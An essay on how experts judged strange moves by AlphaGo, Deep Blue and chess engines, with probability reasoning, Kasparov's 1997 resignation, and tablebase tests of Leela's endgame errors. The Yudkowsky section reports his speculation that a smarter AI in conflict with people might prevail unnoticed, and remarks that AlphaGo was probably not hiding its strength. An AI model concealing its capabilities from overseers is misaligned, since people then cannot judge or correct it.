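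Whether that trade is good depends on its distance from the edge, which Go players measure by counting lines inwards. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes a traditional saying that the fourth line gives influence, the third gives territory and the second gives only defeat. A row of stones on the third line encloses two points of territory for each step along the side, and a row on the fourth line encloses three.

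Players usually make a shoulder hit on the fourth line, against a stone on the third, but AlphaGo played on the fifth line, against a stone that Lee had just placed on the fourth. This let Lee take three points of territory for each step along the side, instead of the usual two. Players were conventionally taught that no amount of influence so early in the game was worth conceding that much.

The idea behind move 37 was rare but not entirely new. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread started by emeraldemon, one player pointed out that the Japanese professional Takemiya had made similar moves even further from the edge, letting opponents take territory on the fourth line while he built a huge centre.

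Lee pushed towards the centre alongside the move 37 stone instead of simply taking the territory on offer, and AlphaGo extended in the same direction. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, describes how the stone later worked together with two earlier Black moves, 15 and 29. Professionals usually save a move like 15 for much later in the game. Move 37 helped make move 15 worthwhile, and Black ended up with 10 points of territory in that area.

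### How the professionals reacted

A viewer in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* describes Redmond putting the stone on his demonstration board during the live broadcast and then moving it elsewhere, apparently thinking that someone had entered the wrong point. According to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, one of the commentators checked the screens for an error and then said, "I think we’re seeing an original move". Redmond told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move had really surprised him, and that he was pretty sure it had surprised Lee too.

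Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, told Google Arts & Culture that move 37 went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human would have played it. A participant in the forum thread had read that Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, and others laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves that day, but the participant did not know whether it was move 37.

In his best-known comment, quoted by Google DeepMind, Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities until he saw "this move", and that AlphaGo was surely creative. At the press conference after the game, he spoke about the whole game, calling himself "quite speechless" and saying he never felt he was leading (British Go Association, *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!*, 2016).

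Accounts of how long Lee thought about his reply range from 12 minutes to more than 15. The longer figure has better support. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an article written during the match, reports that he used over 15 of the 95 minutes he had left. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) also gives 15 minutes.

KataGo's main developer, a strong amateur, explains in the Move 37 discussion that a professional could easily see the move's likely continuations and the shapes they would produce, since it involved no hidden tactics. It was hard to judge whether those shapes would be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, which no human or program can settle by calculation alone. Professionals relied on intuition trained on human games, in which this kind of trade hardly ever occurred. The developer doubts that anyone could put a real explanation of the move into words.

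Professionals' low opinion of AlphaGo also mattered. How far to trust a strange move depends on how often the player finds deep surprises compared with how often it blunders, and after the Fan Hui games many professionals still thought AlphaGo made plenty of mistakes. If Lee's strongest human rival had played the same move, they would probably have spent longer looking for its purpose before suspecting an error.

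### One in ten thousand

After the game, a DeepMind programmer checked AlphaGo's files and found a probability of about one in ten thousand for move 37. Retellings are often unclear about what this probability refers to. Google DeepMind, for example, describes it as the move's chance "of being used".

The figure of about one in ten thousand was the policy network's estimate of the chance that a human in Black's place would pick that point, and Fan Hui explains it the same way. DeepMind had trained this network to predict the moves of strong human players. The figure was not AlphaGo's chance of winning or the chance that AlphaGo would choose the move.

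Such a low probability is not unusual in itself. After 36 moves the board had 325 empty points. If the network had given 25 plausible points a total of 97 percent and divided the remaining 3 percent equally among the other 300, nearly all of them bad moves, each of the 300 would have received exactly one in ten thousand.

AlphaGo found a good move among the unlikely ones by searching. The search formula of its successors shows roughly how this works. It gives an untried move a bonus of c · P · √N, where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of trips so far. Suppose that c is 1, that the program provisionally rates an untried move 0.10 below the current favourite, and that the favourite's own bonus is negligible. The program then tries the move once P · √N exceeds 0.10, which takes 100 trips for a move with a probability of 0.01 and a million for one with a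 probability of 0.0001.

These numbers are invented, but they fit what Redmond learned from DeepMind. Move 37 was at the edge of AlphaGo's search, and the program ranked it first only after analysing the continuations.

Bailey infers that the good results came from AlphaGo's value network, which had learned from self-play. AlphaGo judged positions partly with this network and partly by playing games out quickly to the end, but the moves in those quick games came from a policy trained on human play. Bailey also argues that move 37 was not inevitable. A second training run might never have explored such moves, and because the search was partly random, even the same program might not have tried it.

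Later programs consider the move almost immediately. According to KataGo's developer, a recent KataGo network assigns it a probability of about 25 percent before any search, 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure of one in ten thousand. KataGo's network learned from self-play to predict what its own search would choose, while AlphaGo's policy network had learned to predict human moves. AlphaGo's low figure measured human habits, and the move was not intrinsically hard to find.

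### Was the move right?

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has made the strongest claims for the move. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he calls it decisive and writes that, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

AlphaGo won the game, but a strong player usually wins even after a small mistake. Suppose AlphaGo would have won 95 percent of the time if move 37 was sound and 85 percent of the time if it was slightly bad. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should raise their estimate that the move was sound from 50 to only 53 percent after the win. AlphaGo also won games 1, 3 and 5 without that move.

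The stone's usefulness a hundred moves later is hardly better evidence that move 37 was good. Both players chose the remaining 174 moves with the stone already on the board, and AlphaGo steered towards positions where it helped. If AlphaGo had played somewhere else at move 37, it would have steered towards positions where that other stone helped.

Professionals who commented at the time blamed Lee's loss on moves other than move 37. Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) quotes Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9 dan, who blamed Lee's mistakes in overtime. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* also concludes that move 37 did not win the game.

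AlphaGo's own evaluation adds almost no support for move 37, because the program played the move only because its search rated it best. The evaluation deserves some credit because it was good at judging who was winning. Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo had been confident from about the halfway point, when, as the American Go E-Journal reported, the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. But a program can be right about the likely winner and still be wrong about which of two similar moves is better. The same version of AlphaGo also badly misjudged a position in game 4, which it lost.

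In September 2016 DeepMind published detailed commentaries by Fan Hui and two Chinese 9-dan professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. The commentaries include the assessments AlphaGo made during the games (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*). Professionals who can see a program's assessments are no longer judging its moves independently.

KataGo, a stronger program that DeepMind did not build, is a better judge. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a KataGo analysis on a game-review site, found that KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere and then played the same shoulder hit. In a discussion of the move, KataGo's developer reports that modern programs' evaluations change little over move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was also fine, and both players had other options that were about equally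 good. Another participant in the discussion calls move 37 very good but not optimal by the standards of current engines, which is consistent with KataGo preferring the exchange first.

None of these reports gives winning probabilities or visit counts, so they cannot show exactly how the move compares with the alternatives. KataGo also learned by a method similar to AlphaGo's and might share some of its errors. Still, KataGo never trained on AlphaGo's evaluations, and its agreement is much better evidence that the move was good than AlphaGo's win is.

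The fact that other moves were about as good counts against calling move 37 decisive. The steady evaluation does not by itself show that the move was unimportant. If a program judged every position perfectly, its evaluation would already be based on the best play, so even a brilliant move would leave it unchanged and only mistakes would change it.

The professionals were wrong to think that move 37 was a mistake. But a professional who had rejected it and played one of the good alternatives would have lost little or nothing.

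### Moves that looked slack

Later in the same game, at move 167, AlphaGo played what commentators took for a blatant mistake, because it seemed to give Lee a chance to fight back. The 8-dan professional An Younggil suggested that a slack-looking move from AlphaGo might be a sign that it had already won. AlphaGo would give up points for safety when it was ahead, since only the win counted. Lee was only a few points behind when he resigned, according to the British Go Association, but a small margin against an opponent that plays this way does not mean that the loser came close to winning.

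An's suggestion is reasonable, but anyone who already believes the program is winning can use it to excuse any bad move, even a real blunder. To tell a harmless move from a blunder, an observer has to know how the move changed the winning chances, and the commentators could not see AlphaGo's estimate during the match. A KataGo user can now compare the estimated lead with the winning probability. If the lead falls from eight points to five while the winning probability stays at 99 percent, the move was slack but harmless, at least by KataGo's evaluation.

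### From Seoul to Wuzhen

On the rest day after game 2, Redmond advised Lee to play openings he knew and stop worrying about whether AlphaGo knew them too. Redmond thought Lee did play in his own style in game 3. Lee also started a huge ko fight, in which the players could capture and recapture single stones forever if the rules didn't forbid immediate recapture. Each player therefore has to make a threat elsewhere before taking back. AlphaGo handled the fight and won after 176 moves with eight and a half minutes left on its clock, while Lee had used all his time.

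Lee had now lost with an unfamiliar opening, with cautious play and with his own style. Professionals quickly changed their view of strange moves. After game 4, the Korean 9 dan Song Taegon told Google that people had begun to rethink moves they used to consider undesirable or bad.

Around New Year 2017, a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, played 60 fast online games against top professionals and won them all. KataGo's developer writes that in many of these games, according to modern programs' evaluations, the human was already doing very badly by the end of the opening. This is better evidence that AlphaGo's unusual openings were good than the 60 wins alone, since a program could play a poor opening and still win by outplaying its opponent later.

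In May 2017 Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. In the second game he offered to sacrifice two of his groups to capture two larger ones. According to the American Go E-Journal, AlphaGo ended the fight with a quiet connecting move that gave Ke enormous gains in the lower left but brought AlphaGo even larger ones in the lower right. Ke said afterwards that AlphaGo had played much like a human the year before but now played "like the God of Go" (Fortune, 2017).

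Versions of AlphaGo had won 72 games and lost one across the matches with Fan, Lee and Ke and the online series, so professionals now had good reason to presume that an odd move from it was sound. Baker and Fan quote Zhou Ruiyang as saying that no move was impossible to play any more. But players who no longer trust the old rules cannot use them to recognise a program's real mistakes. Commenting in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* on a game the program played against itself, Fan had to assure readers that White's move 20 was not a misprint.

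Baker and Fan describe a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones in a row on the second line, which a Go saying associates with defeat. The stones gained only 4 points of territory and gave White a strong position facing the centre. But they kept two groups of White stones apart, and AlphaGo gradually reduced White's influence from both ends and won.

### The early corner invasion

The 3-3 point is the intersection on the third line from both edges of a corner. When an opponent holds a corner with a single stone on the 4-4 point, one step diagonally closer to the centre, a player can invade at 3-3 and take the corner territory. Teachers had long advised against this in the opening because the textbook sequence lets the opponent build a strong wall facing the rest of the board, which is worth most when the board is nearly empty.

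Baker and Fan explain that AlphaGo invaded early but left out some of the textbook moves. The invader's corner is then a little less secure, but the opponent's wall is weaker, and the invader can still escape along the side or finish the sequence later. The old advice was sound for the full sequence, but teachers had not considered stopping halfway.

Professionals could understand this reason and test it in their own games, which was much harder with move 37. By April 2017 at least one had tried the new invasion in an official game, and it later became a normal part of professional openings. In one opening position, though, DeepMind's later teaching tool rated the invasion only 0.1 percentage points above a standard move that strengthens a corner.

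## When was a strange machine move simply a mistake?

By 2017 Go professionals tended to assume that an odd move from AlphaGo was sound. Two earlier games show that such an assumption can be wrong. In 1997 Kasparov resigned a game against Deep Blue that he could almost certainly have drawn, because he assumed the machine could not have overlooked the draw. In March 2016 AlphaGo lost its fourth game against Lee Sedol after misjudging a fight for several moves in a row.

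### Deep Blue's random move

Kasparov was already winning the first game of the 1997 match when Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 on its 44th turn. The move lost at once, and Deep Blue's team resigned after Kasparov's reply. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers, said in the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014) that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would have prolonged the game as long as possible, but at the last second a bug made it play a random move instead.

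Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of the engineers, gives more detail in his book *Behind Deep Blue*, quoted in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* The program had meant to play its rook to f5. The same bug, related to how the program managed its time, had already made a smaller version throw away a pawn in a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. The team had been searching for it for over a month, and a colleague fixed it on the night after game 1.

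### Did the move unsettle Kasparov?

In a popular version of the story, this random move cost Kasparov the match. The statistician Nate Silver argued in *The Signal and the Noise* that it badly shook Kasparov's confidence. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston quotes the book's claim that he thought "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence".

The bug is well documented, but the evidence for its effect on Kasparov is thin. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. He suspects that Kasparov then overestimated the machine and so missed a draw in game 2, but he told Foo that he does not know whether this is true. Through his longtime aide Mig Greengard, Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his later play.

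Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* is consistent with his denial that he was fooled, though a proud player might deny it anyway. In an excerpt that Leto posted in the forum thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, Kasparov recalls wondering, as he lost game 2, how "the time-wasting computer from game one" could be playing so well. He probably would not have remembered the machine that way if he had taken the rook move for genius.

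Some retellings also confuse two moves. Finley, in Wired, connects the bug with a remark by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan about "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead", which Seirawan said had sent Kasparov "into a tizzy". Deep Blue was losing at the end of game 1, so it was not defending while ahead. The remark fits game 2, and Albert Silver (2015) applies it to that game in *Deep Blue's cheating move*.

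Robert Hyatt, a computer scientist who wrote the chess program Crafty, calls the story about Kasparov's confidence idle speculation. At first he also doubted there had been a bug. Another participant in the thread pointed out that Hyatt had suggested the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could see, which would have meant an extremely deep search. Hyatt accepted that there was a bug after reading the passages from Hsu's book. His first reaction makes it more believable that someone on Kasparov's team made the same mistake, but it isn't evidence about Kasparov himself.

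### A good move that looked human

In game 2 Kasparov set a trap of a kind that had worked against other programs. He offered pawns that a program would take if it put a high value on material, and taking them would have given his pieces room to attack. Deep Blue did not take them. On move 36 it exchanged a pair of pawns, and on move 37 it placed a bishop on e4, where it blocked Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he accused IBM of letting a grandmaster interfere.

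Both moves were sound. Albert Silver reports that the leading engines of 2015 all chose Deep Blue's 36th move. They also kept a strong advantage after the queen move Kasparov expected, as long as White did not then take the pawns. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster on the IBM team, commented under Silver's article that the machine's logs show each move was its top choice just before it was played.

Hyatt reproduces the log for move 37. Deep Blue rated the queen move highest until it searched one level deeper and that move's score fell from 55 to 32. After about three minutes of calculation, it switched to the bishop move, which scored 37. An ordinary search had found a flaw in the greedy queen move, though the choice of the bishop move looked like human caution.

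Kasparov later withdrew the charge. In the excerpts that Leto posted, he writes that he was wrong and owes the Deep Blue team an apology. The bishop move had convinced him that he was facing something extraordinary. The engine on his laptop now picks it in less than ten seconds, but rates it nearly equal to the queen move.

### A resignation in a drawn position

By move 45 Kasparov had defended a passive position for hours. Deep Blue attacked his queen with a rook, and he resigned. He had noticed one last try, giving up a bishop and checking the white king with his queen. If the checks never ended, the position would keep repeating and the game would be a draw by perpetual check.

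Kasparov rejected the idea largely because of what he believed about his opponent. Computers were especially good at calculating long series of checks. One move earlier, Deep Blue had moved its king out of check towards the centre, although the king would have been safer near the corner. Kasparov thought it inconceivable that the machine would allow a perpetual check when it had such simple ways to prevent one, so he concluded that there was no draw.

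The next day, on the way to lunch, his team told him that Black had a draw. The Independent printed the main line, in which Black moves the queen to e3, lets White take the bishop, and then moves a rook to e8. The black queen can then keep giving check. One computer found a better try for White, pawn to h4, but further analysis showed that pawn to h5 saves Black.

A participant in the forum thread *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2* recalls that several people spent all night with every computer they had to convince everyone that the position was drawn. In the thread where Leto posted the excerpts, Milos wrote that the drawing line always leads to drawn endings with seven pieces, few enough for a tablebase to settle, but Lyudmil Tsvetkov replied that White wins in every line. Another participant, who had long doubted the draw, checked the published lines and accepted that the position was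 drawn. Tsvetkov replied but did not refute those lines. Nobody has proved the draw by examining every possible continuation, but the analysis strongly favours it.

Kasparov writes that several of Deep Blue's last moves were blunders that could have thrown away its win. Hsu's book covers the final rook move under the heading "A Bad Move That Wins". Every search stops somewhere, and the series of checks that would have drawn the game probably ran past the point where Deep Blue's search stopped. Kasparov's belief that computers see long series of checks was still reasonable.

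Greengard told Foo that against a human, Kasparov would have tried the checks, thinking his opponent might have miscalculated, but he gave the computer the benefit of the doubt. Kasparov also writes that he would never have resigned that position against a person. If he had drawn and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. He blames his shame over the resignation for his poor form in the remaining games, of which he drew three and lost one.

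Kasparov had seen none of Deep Blue's games before the match, and he calls IBM's decision to hide them the strongest move of the match. In the second game he first underrated the machine's judgement and then, after the bishop move, overrated its calculation. A few dozen earlier games would have shown him how its play combined strong moves with inaccurate ones.

### Lee's wedge

Lee Sedol had already lost the match before game 4. Playing White, he was behind when he played move 78 between two black stones in the centre, a move Go players call a wedge. AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, and Lee won after 180 moves.

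Hassabis said in an interview that AlphaGo had put the chance of Lee's wedge in game 4 at less than one in 10,000. Participants in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* took this to be the policy network's probability. That network had learned from human games, in which such a move would have been very rare, so AlphaGo's search had probably spent almost no time on the wedge before Lee played it. Move 37 of game 2 had a similarly low probability, but there AlphaGo was choosing its own move rather than anticipating its opponent's, and its search eventually found it.

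The low probability explains why AlphaGo did not prevent the wedge, but not fully why it replied badly, because once the stone was on the board the program could search from the new position. One participant in the thread suggested that it had little saved analysis to build on. Another replied that AlphaGo spent its usual time of about a minute on move 79, and that thinking longer would probably not have helped, since its evaluation did not fall until eight moves later.

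Hassabis wrote during the game that the mistake came at move 79 and that AlphaGo "only came to that realisation on around move 87". He said the value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 percent at move 79. AlphaGo therefore played four moves, from 79 to 85, in a fight that was going badly while its value network still rated it the favourite.

When the evaluation finally dropped, AlphaGo took longer over its move and then began to play badly in ways that anyone could see. Like other programs that maximise their chance of winning, it tended to gamble when it was behind. A crude threat that works only if the opponent ignores it may score as well as any other move, and it may also delay the bad outcome beyond what the search examines. These moves were mistakes, but the game had already turned against AlphaGo because of an earlier error that was much harder to see.

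At the press conference, Hassabis praised Lee's wedge as brilliant and said it had pressured AlphaGo into a mistake. One participant in the thread saw the change of emphasis as good public relations. The two accounts are compatible, since Lee's move could pose a difficult problem and AlphaGo could still make a mistake in answering it.

Players in the thread also argued about whether AlphaGo's search counts as reading, the Go player's word for working out a sequence in one's head. Robert Jasiek said it did not, because the program only samples continuations and leaves arbitrary gaps, and he thought AlphaGo lost because it never verified its answer. Another player objected that by this standard humans do not read either. On either view, the search could examine many continuations and miss the one that matters.

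### Does move 78 work?

Solomon, a strong amateur, argues that AlphaGo had a better reply to the wedge, which many admirers called a divine move. He says that playing directly below Lee's stone, at L10 instead of K10, would have left Lee worse off. An Younggil, the 8-dan professional who had commented on AlphaGo's slack moves in game 2, said he did not see L10 while watching. Solomon also noted that Gu Li and Ke Jie had discussed the wedge in their broadcasts without examining L10.

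If Solomon is right, move 78 works only if the opponent answers it wrongly, but that does not make it a bad move. In a position lost against perfect play, every move fails against the best reply, so the sensible choice is the move the opponent is most likely to answer wrongly. Solomon first called move 78, a wedge, a kind of trick, but retracted this because he thought it was also Lee's best available move.

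Humans did this analysis in the days after the game, and a check with a stronger program would be stronger evidence. Still, it suggests that spectators can misjudge a person's move in the same way as a machine's. They saw a surprising move followed by a win and concluded that the move was correct, although the win depended on AlphaGo's reply.

### What Yudkowsky inferred and withdrew

The case for never second-guessing AlphaGo looked strong between games 2 and 4. Yudkowsky (2016) made that case in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, a post he wrote after game 2 and published while AlphaGo was winning game 3.

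Professionals who analysed the first two games thought that Lee had a good position for a time before AlphaGo gained the advantage. Yudkowsky suspected instead that Lee's winning chances had shrunk steadily as he made small errors that no human could detect. AlphaGo did not need a visible lead in territory to be winning, so the board could look even when AlphaGo was ahead. He wrote that, for all anyone knew, AlphaGo could beat Lee even after giving him a one-stone handicap.

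His comment on the professionals who thought AlphaGo was making mistakes was "Ha ha." He accepted that AlphaGo did not play perfectly, but claimed that human professionals could not see where it went wrong. He concluded that AlphaGo was instrumentally efficient relative to them, so they should trust its moves over their own.

He gave two reasons why professionals could not see the errors. AlphaGo examined more moves than a human has time for, and humans often lacked the knowledge to judge a move even after seeing it. He compared them to people in the 11th century who would not see from a diagram of an air conditioner how it could cool a house, because they did not know how pressure relates to heat.

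People used to explain an early chess program's moves by its habits, such as a tendency to move the queen. Yudkowsky argued that such explanations stopped being useful as programs improved. In his view, the best a human could do was imagine a time machine that looks into the future and picks a move that leads to a win. Anyone who could describe a systematic difference between the program's moves and the time machine's would have found a weakness in the program.

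He also drew lessons for more powerful AI. He thought people in conflict with something smarter than themselves may not learn that anything is wrong until they have lost, although AlphaGo was probably not hiding its strength on purpose. He also expected programs to pass quickly through the human range, and estimated that AI had been about as good as the best Go players for "a week in late January".

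AlphaGo's loss in game 4 led him to take part of this back. In an addition to the post, he wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for humans to understand but a few were actually stupid. He added that the close-looking games might come from a quirk of its search method rather than from play beyond human understanding, which is the kind of explanation by habit he had just told his readers to give up.

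In a note at the top of the post, he calls it "at least partially invalidated" and introduces the "Kasparov Window", in which machine play is partly superhuman but flawed enough for a human to understand, exploit and sometimes defeat. He thinks this window might be wider than he had assumed, but he does not conclude that AlphaGo was only slightly better than Lee. He keeps the whole argument for chess, where he says programs left the window years before. Arbital's entry on efficiency is more cautious and says a grandmaster with hours to think might find an engine's mistake.

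Game 4 showed that AlphaGo made errors a human could exploit. It is weaker evidence that professionals could identify those errors at the time, because An also missed the better reply to the wedge. Researchers later found weaknesses in KataGo too, so Go engines remained exploitable for longer than the next few matches suggested.

### How likely is a bad-looking move to be an error?

Before game 4, Yudkowsky treated a bad-looking move from AlphaGo as almost certainly sound. Afterwards he allowed that some were unsound, because he had raised his estimate of how often AlphaGo went wrong, not because the professionals had become better at judging its moves.

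The chance that a bad-looking move is an error depends heavily on how often the engine errs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent of an engine's moves are errors, and that 80 percent of the errors and 2 percent of the sound moves look bad to an expert. Out of 10,000 moves, the expert would flag 80 of the 100 errors and 198 of the 9,900 sound moves. Of those 278 flagged moves, 80, or 29 percent, would be errors.

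Now suppose the engine makes one error in 10,000 moves and the expert judges moves just as well as before. In a million moves, 80 of the 100 errors look bad to the expert, but so do 19,998 sound moves, so only 0.4 percent of the bad-looking moves are errors.

| Share of moves that are errors | Chance that a bad-looking move is an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 3.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% |

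Even if the expert wrongly suspected only 0.2 percent of sound moves, a tenth as many as before, 96 percent of the bad-looking moves from the engine with the lowest error rate would still be sound.

The expert cannot work out an engine's error rate from a single game. Over 40 moves, the engine that errs once in 100 moves would make about 1.1 bad-looking moves on average, and the engine that errs once in 10,000 would make about 0.8. To tell them apart by counting such moves, the expert would need dozens of games and would have to know exactly how often sound moves look bad to them. Someone therefore has to check the suspicious moves afterwards, as the volunteers did overnight in 1997. Deep Blue's engineers knew from the training match that it sometimes played at random, but Kasparov had no way to know this.

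The calculation also applies one error rate to every move, but real errors tend to cluster. Suppose 30 percent of a program's moves are errors once it has misread a fight. A move that looks bad to the same expert is then an error 94 percent of the time. Spectators who distrusted AlphaGo's moves late in game 4 were right, even if they had been wrong about move 37 three days earlier.

How much it matters whether a strange move was a mistake depends on what the expert can do with the answer. When Deep Blue left its king in the open, Kasparov could have tested the move by playing on, since resigning earned him no points. If he had thought there was a 29 percent chance that the move was an error that allowed a draw, playing on would have been worth about 0.14 points to him. At 0.4 percent, it would have been worth 0.002 points, and a tired player might reasonably have preferred to save his energy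 for the next game. Kasparov gives this as one of his reasons for resigning.

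## How do chess professionals use evaluations they cannot verify, and how often are these wrong?

Kasparov learned only the day after he resigned that computers could find a draw. Professionals now have far stronger programs and consult them before and after nearly every game, though never during one. They cannot confirm most of the output by their own analysis, but they can check it in other ways, and researchers have used similar checks to look for errors. Engines rarely make serious errors in ordinary positions, but they have repeatedly misjudged a few recognisable kinds of position.

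### Preparing with an engine, playing without one

Before a game, a professional uses Stockfish or Leela to study the openings the opponent is likely to choose, and memorises the moves that score well. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a sociologist's study of professional chess, describes the goal as knowing more of these lines than the opponent. One French grandmaster faced a computer-prepared piece sacrifice 18 moves into his favourite opening. He had to work out his reply with his clock running, although his opponent's engine had already solved the position at home.

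The player who springs such a surprise may not understand it either. A commentator at the 2024 World Championship called the gap between computer preparation and a player's own understanding "terrible", because "your assistant, the computer, is far, far too strong for you". The gap matters once the opponent leaves the memorised line. The new move may be weaker than the one the engine expected, but the player has to work out why without the engine. Anicker finds that players often make mistakes soon after this point.

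Some grandmasters therefore deliberately choose slightly worse moves to avoid their opponents' preparation. Anicker thinks this explains a finding that elite players have become a little less precise in recent years. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it against other explanations.

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, interviewed four titled players, including two grandmasters, about how they use engines. One considered a search depth of 30 the minimum for preparation. Another said the depth of 18 available on Chess.com was not bad but "can definitely make mistakes".

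The researchers also asked how large a change in the evaluation must be to matter. One player said an edge of 0.3 can be significant in a quiet opening such as the Italian Game. In a chaotic position, a player might accept a move that worsens the engine's evaluation of their position by five pawns if a human opponent is unlikely to find the refutation.

### The bar beside the board

Commentators at the 2013 World Championship were strong players, but they worked without an engine, so any viewer running one on a laptop could see when they were wrong. From 2014 on, broadcasts showed an evaluation bar, a strip beside the board indicating which side is better, and by how much, according to the engine. The bar does not show which move the engine would play, so the commentators still have something to explain.

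Anicker studied about 271 hours of commentary from 11 top events between 2013 and 2024. Commentators usually start from the engine's evaluation bar, and they withdraw or soften an opinion as soon as the bar moves against it. When they praise a move that the engine does not support, they tend to qualify the praise. Anicker counted 24 uses of "practically speaking" for this purpose.

This is good evidence that commentators defer to engines, but it cannot show that they defer too much. Over-reliance would mean abandoning a correct opinion for a wrong evaluation, and Anicker did not check which of the abandoned opinions were correct. A researcher could measure over-reliance by showing grandmasters positions that an engine is known to misjudge and counting how many change a correct answer after seeing the evaluation bar.

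Anicker quotes the German grandmaster Vincent Keymer as saying that "engines cannot be corrected anymore by human players". Chess sites make the same assumption when they score a player's "accuracy" by how closely the moves match the engine's preferences, so a player who found a better move than the engine would get a lower score for it.

The standard also changes with each new engine version. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reruns positions from the match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8. Grandmaster Daniel King had picked out two positions that Stockfish 8 misjudged. In another, a later version of Stockfish marks Stockfish 8's move as a crucial mistake. Stockfish 8 was the best engine available to download in 2017, so a player who trusted it in that position would have learned a bad move.

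### What a few engine moves are worth

A player who follows advice without understanding it can still gain a lot. Keren made weakened copies of Stockfish play each other while a full-strength copy supplied a few of White's moves in each game. After each supplied move, White had to continue without help, like a professional whose preparation has run out.

| Engine moves supplied | White's average score, random moments | White's average score, chosen moments |
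|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.91 |

By the Elo formula, a score of 0.67 corresponds to an advantage of about 120 rating points, and 0.91 to about 400. Nearly all of this advantage comes from choosing when to step in. Five engine moves at random moments raised the score only to 0.585, because the weaker player would usually have found a move almost as good. In one version of the experiment with a single engine move, the helper stepped in only when its move raised White's expected score by at least 0.205 points.

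Opening preparation does not allow that kind of timing, because the memorised moves all come at the start of the game. But a player who could see an evaluation bar would know when to look harder, which may help a lot even without a suggested move.

The players in these games were programs, and people would probably gain less. Keren found that humans scored about 0.08 points less than engines in games that had reached equally good positions. Grandmasters also play fewer moves that an engine could improve by a fifth of a point. The experiment still shows that unexplained advice can be worth following if it comes from a much stronger player.

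### Ways to check an evaluation

The quickest check is to read the engine's main line, the sequence of moves it predicts for both sides. This often resolves an objection at once, for example by showing that a player who sacrifices a knight regains the material three moves later. But the engine chose the moves for both players, so any defence it overlooked will also be missing from the line.

A player can also test an objection by playing it against the engine. If the engine refutes it quickly, the player can see why the idea fails. Losing the whole game is much weaker evidence that the evaluation was right, because Stockfish would beat a grandmaster from many equal positions. Letting the engine play both sides is more informative. If one side is supposedly winning easily but has made no progress after a hundred moves, the evaluation was probably wrong.

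Searching longer helps when the engine has stopped too early or discarded an important line, but it helps less when the winning side cannot make progress, because a deeper search only finds more ways to move the pieces back and forth.

An engine built on different principles can expose another engine's errors that extra time does not fix. Leela, for example, can overlook a forced win that begins with unlikely-looking moves. In a puzzle described in *Chess AI* (2021), Leela examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate. Of those positions, 92.5 percent followed a promising-looking capture and only 7.4 percent followed the check that starts the mating line. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives another position in which Leela missed a forced mate after examining more than a million positions. An alpha-beta search, the kind Stockfish uses, would typically find that mate almost instantly.

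When Stockfish and Leela agree, a player has more reason to believe them, but how much more depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each misjudges one position in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will misjudge one position in 10,000, so agreement cuts the risk of error to a hundredth. If half of Stockfish's errors are also Leela's, both will misjudge one in 200, and agreement only halves the risk.

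Stockfish and Leela probably share some errors, because Stockfish's current network was trained on Leela's scores and both programs were trained mostly on games between engines, where some kinds of position rarely arise.

Only a tablebase can settle whether an evaluation is correct. Lichess has offered free access to a complete set for up to seven pieces since revoof announced it in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. No human or computer knows what perfect play is in openings and middlegames, according to slides from the University of Alberta (2024). Professionals do most of their preparation in those phases.

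### What tablebases show about engine errors

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) tested Leela on nine kinds of endgame with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They used every position in which a player could spoil the result, and compared Leela's move with the tablebase. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so slow wins were not penalized.

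With a search of just 400 positions per move, Leela's strong network made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames. These are the results with four pieces:

| Pieces besides the kings | Positions | Mistakes, network alone | Mistakes, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
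| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

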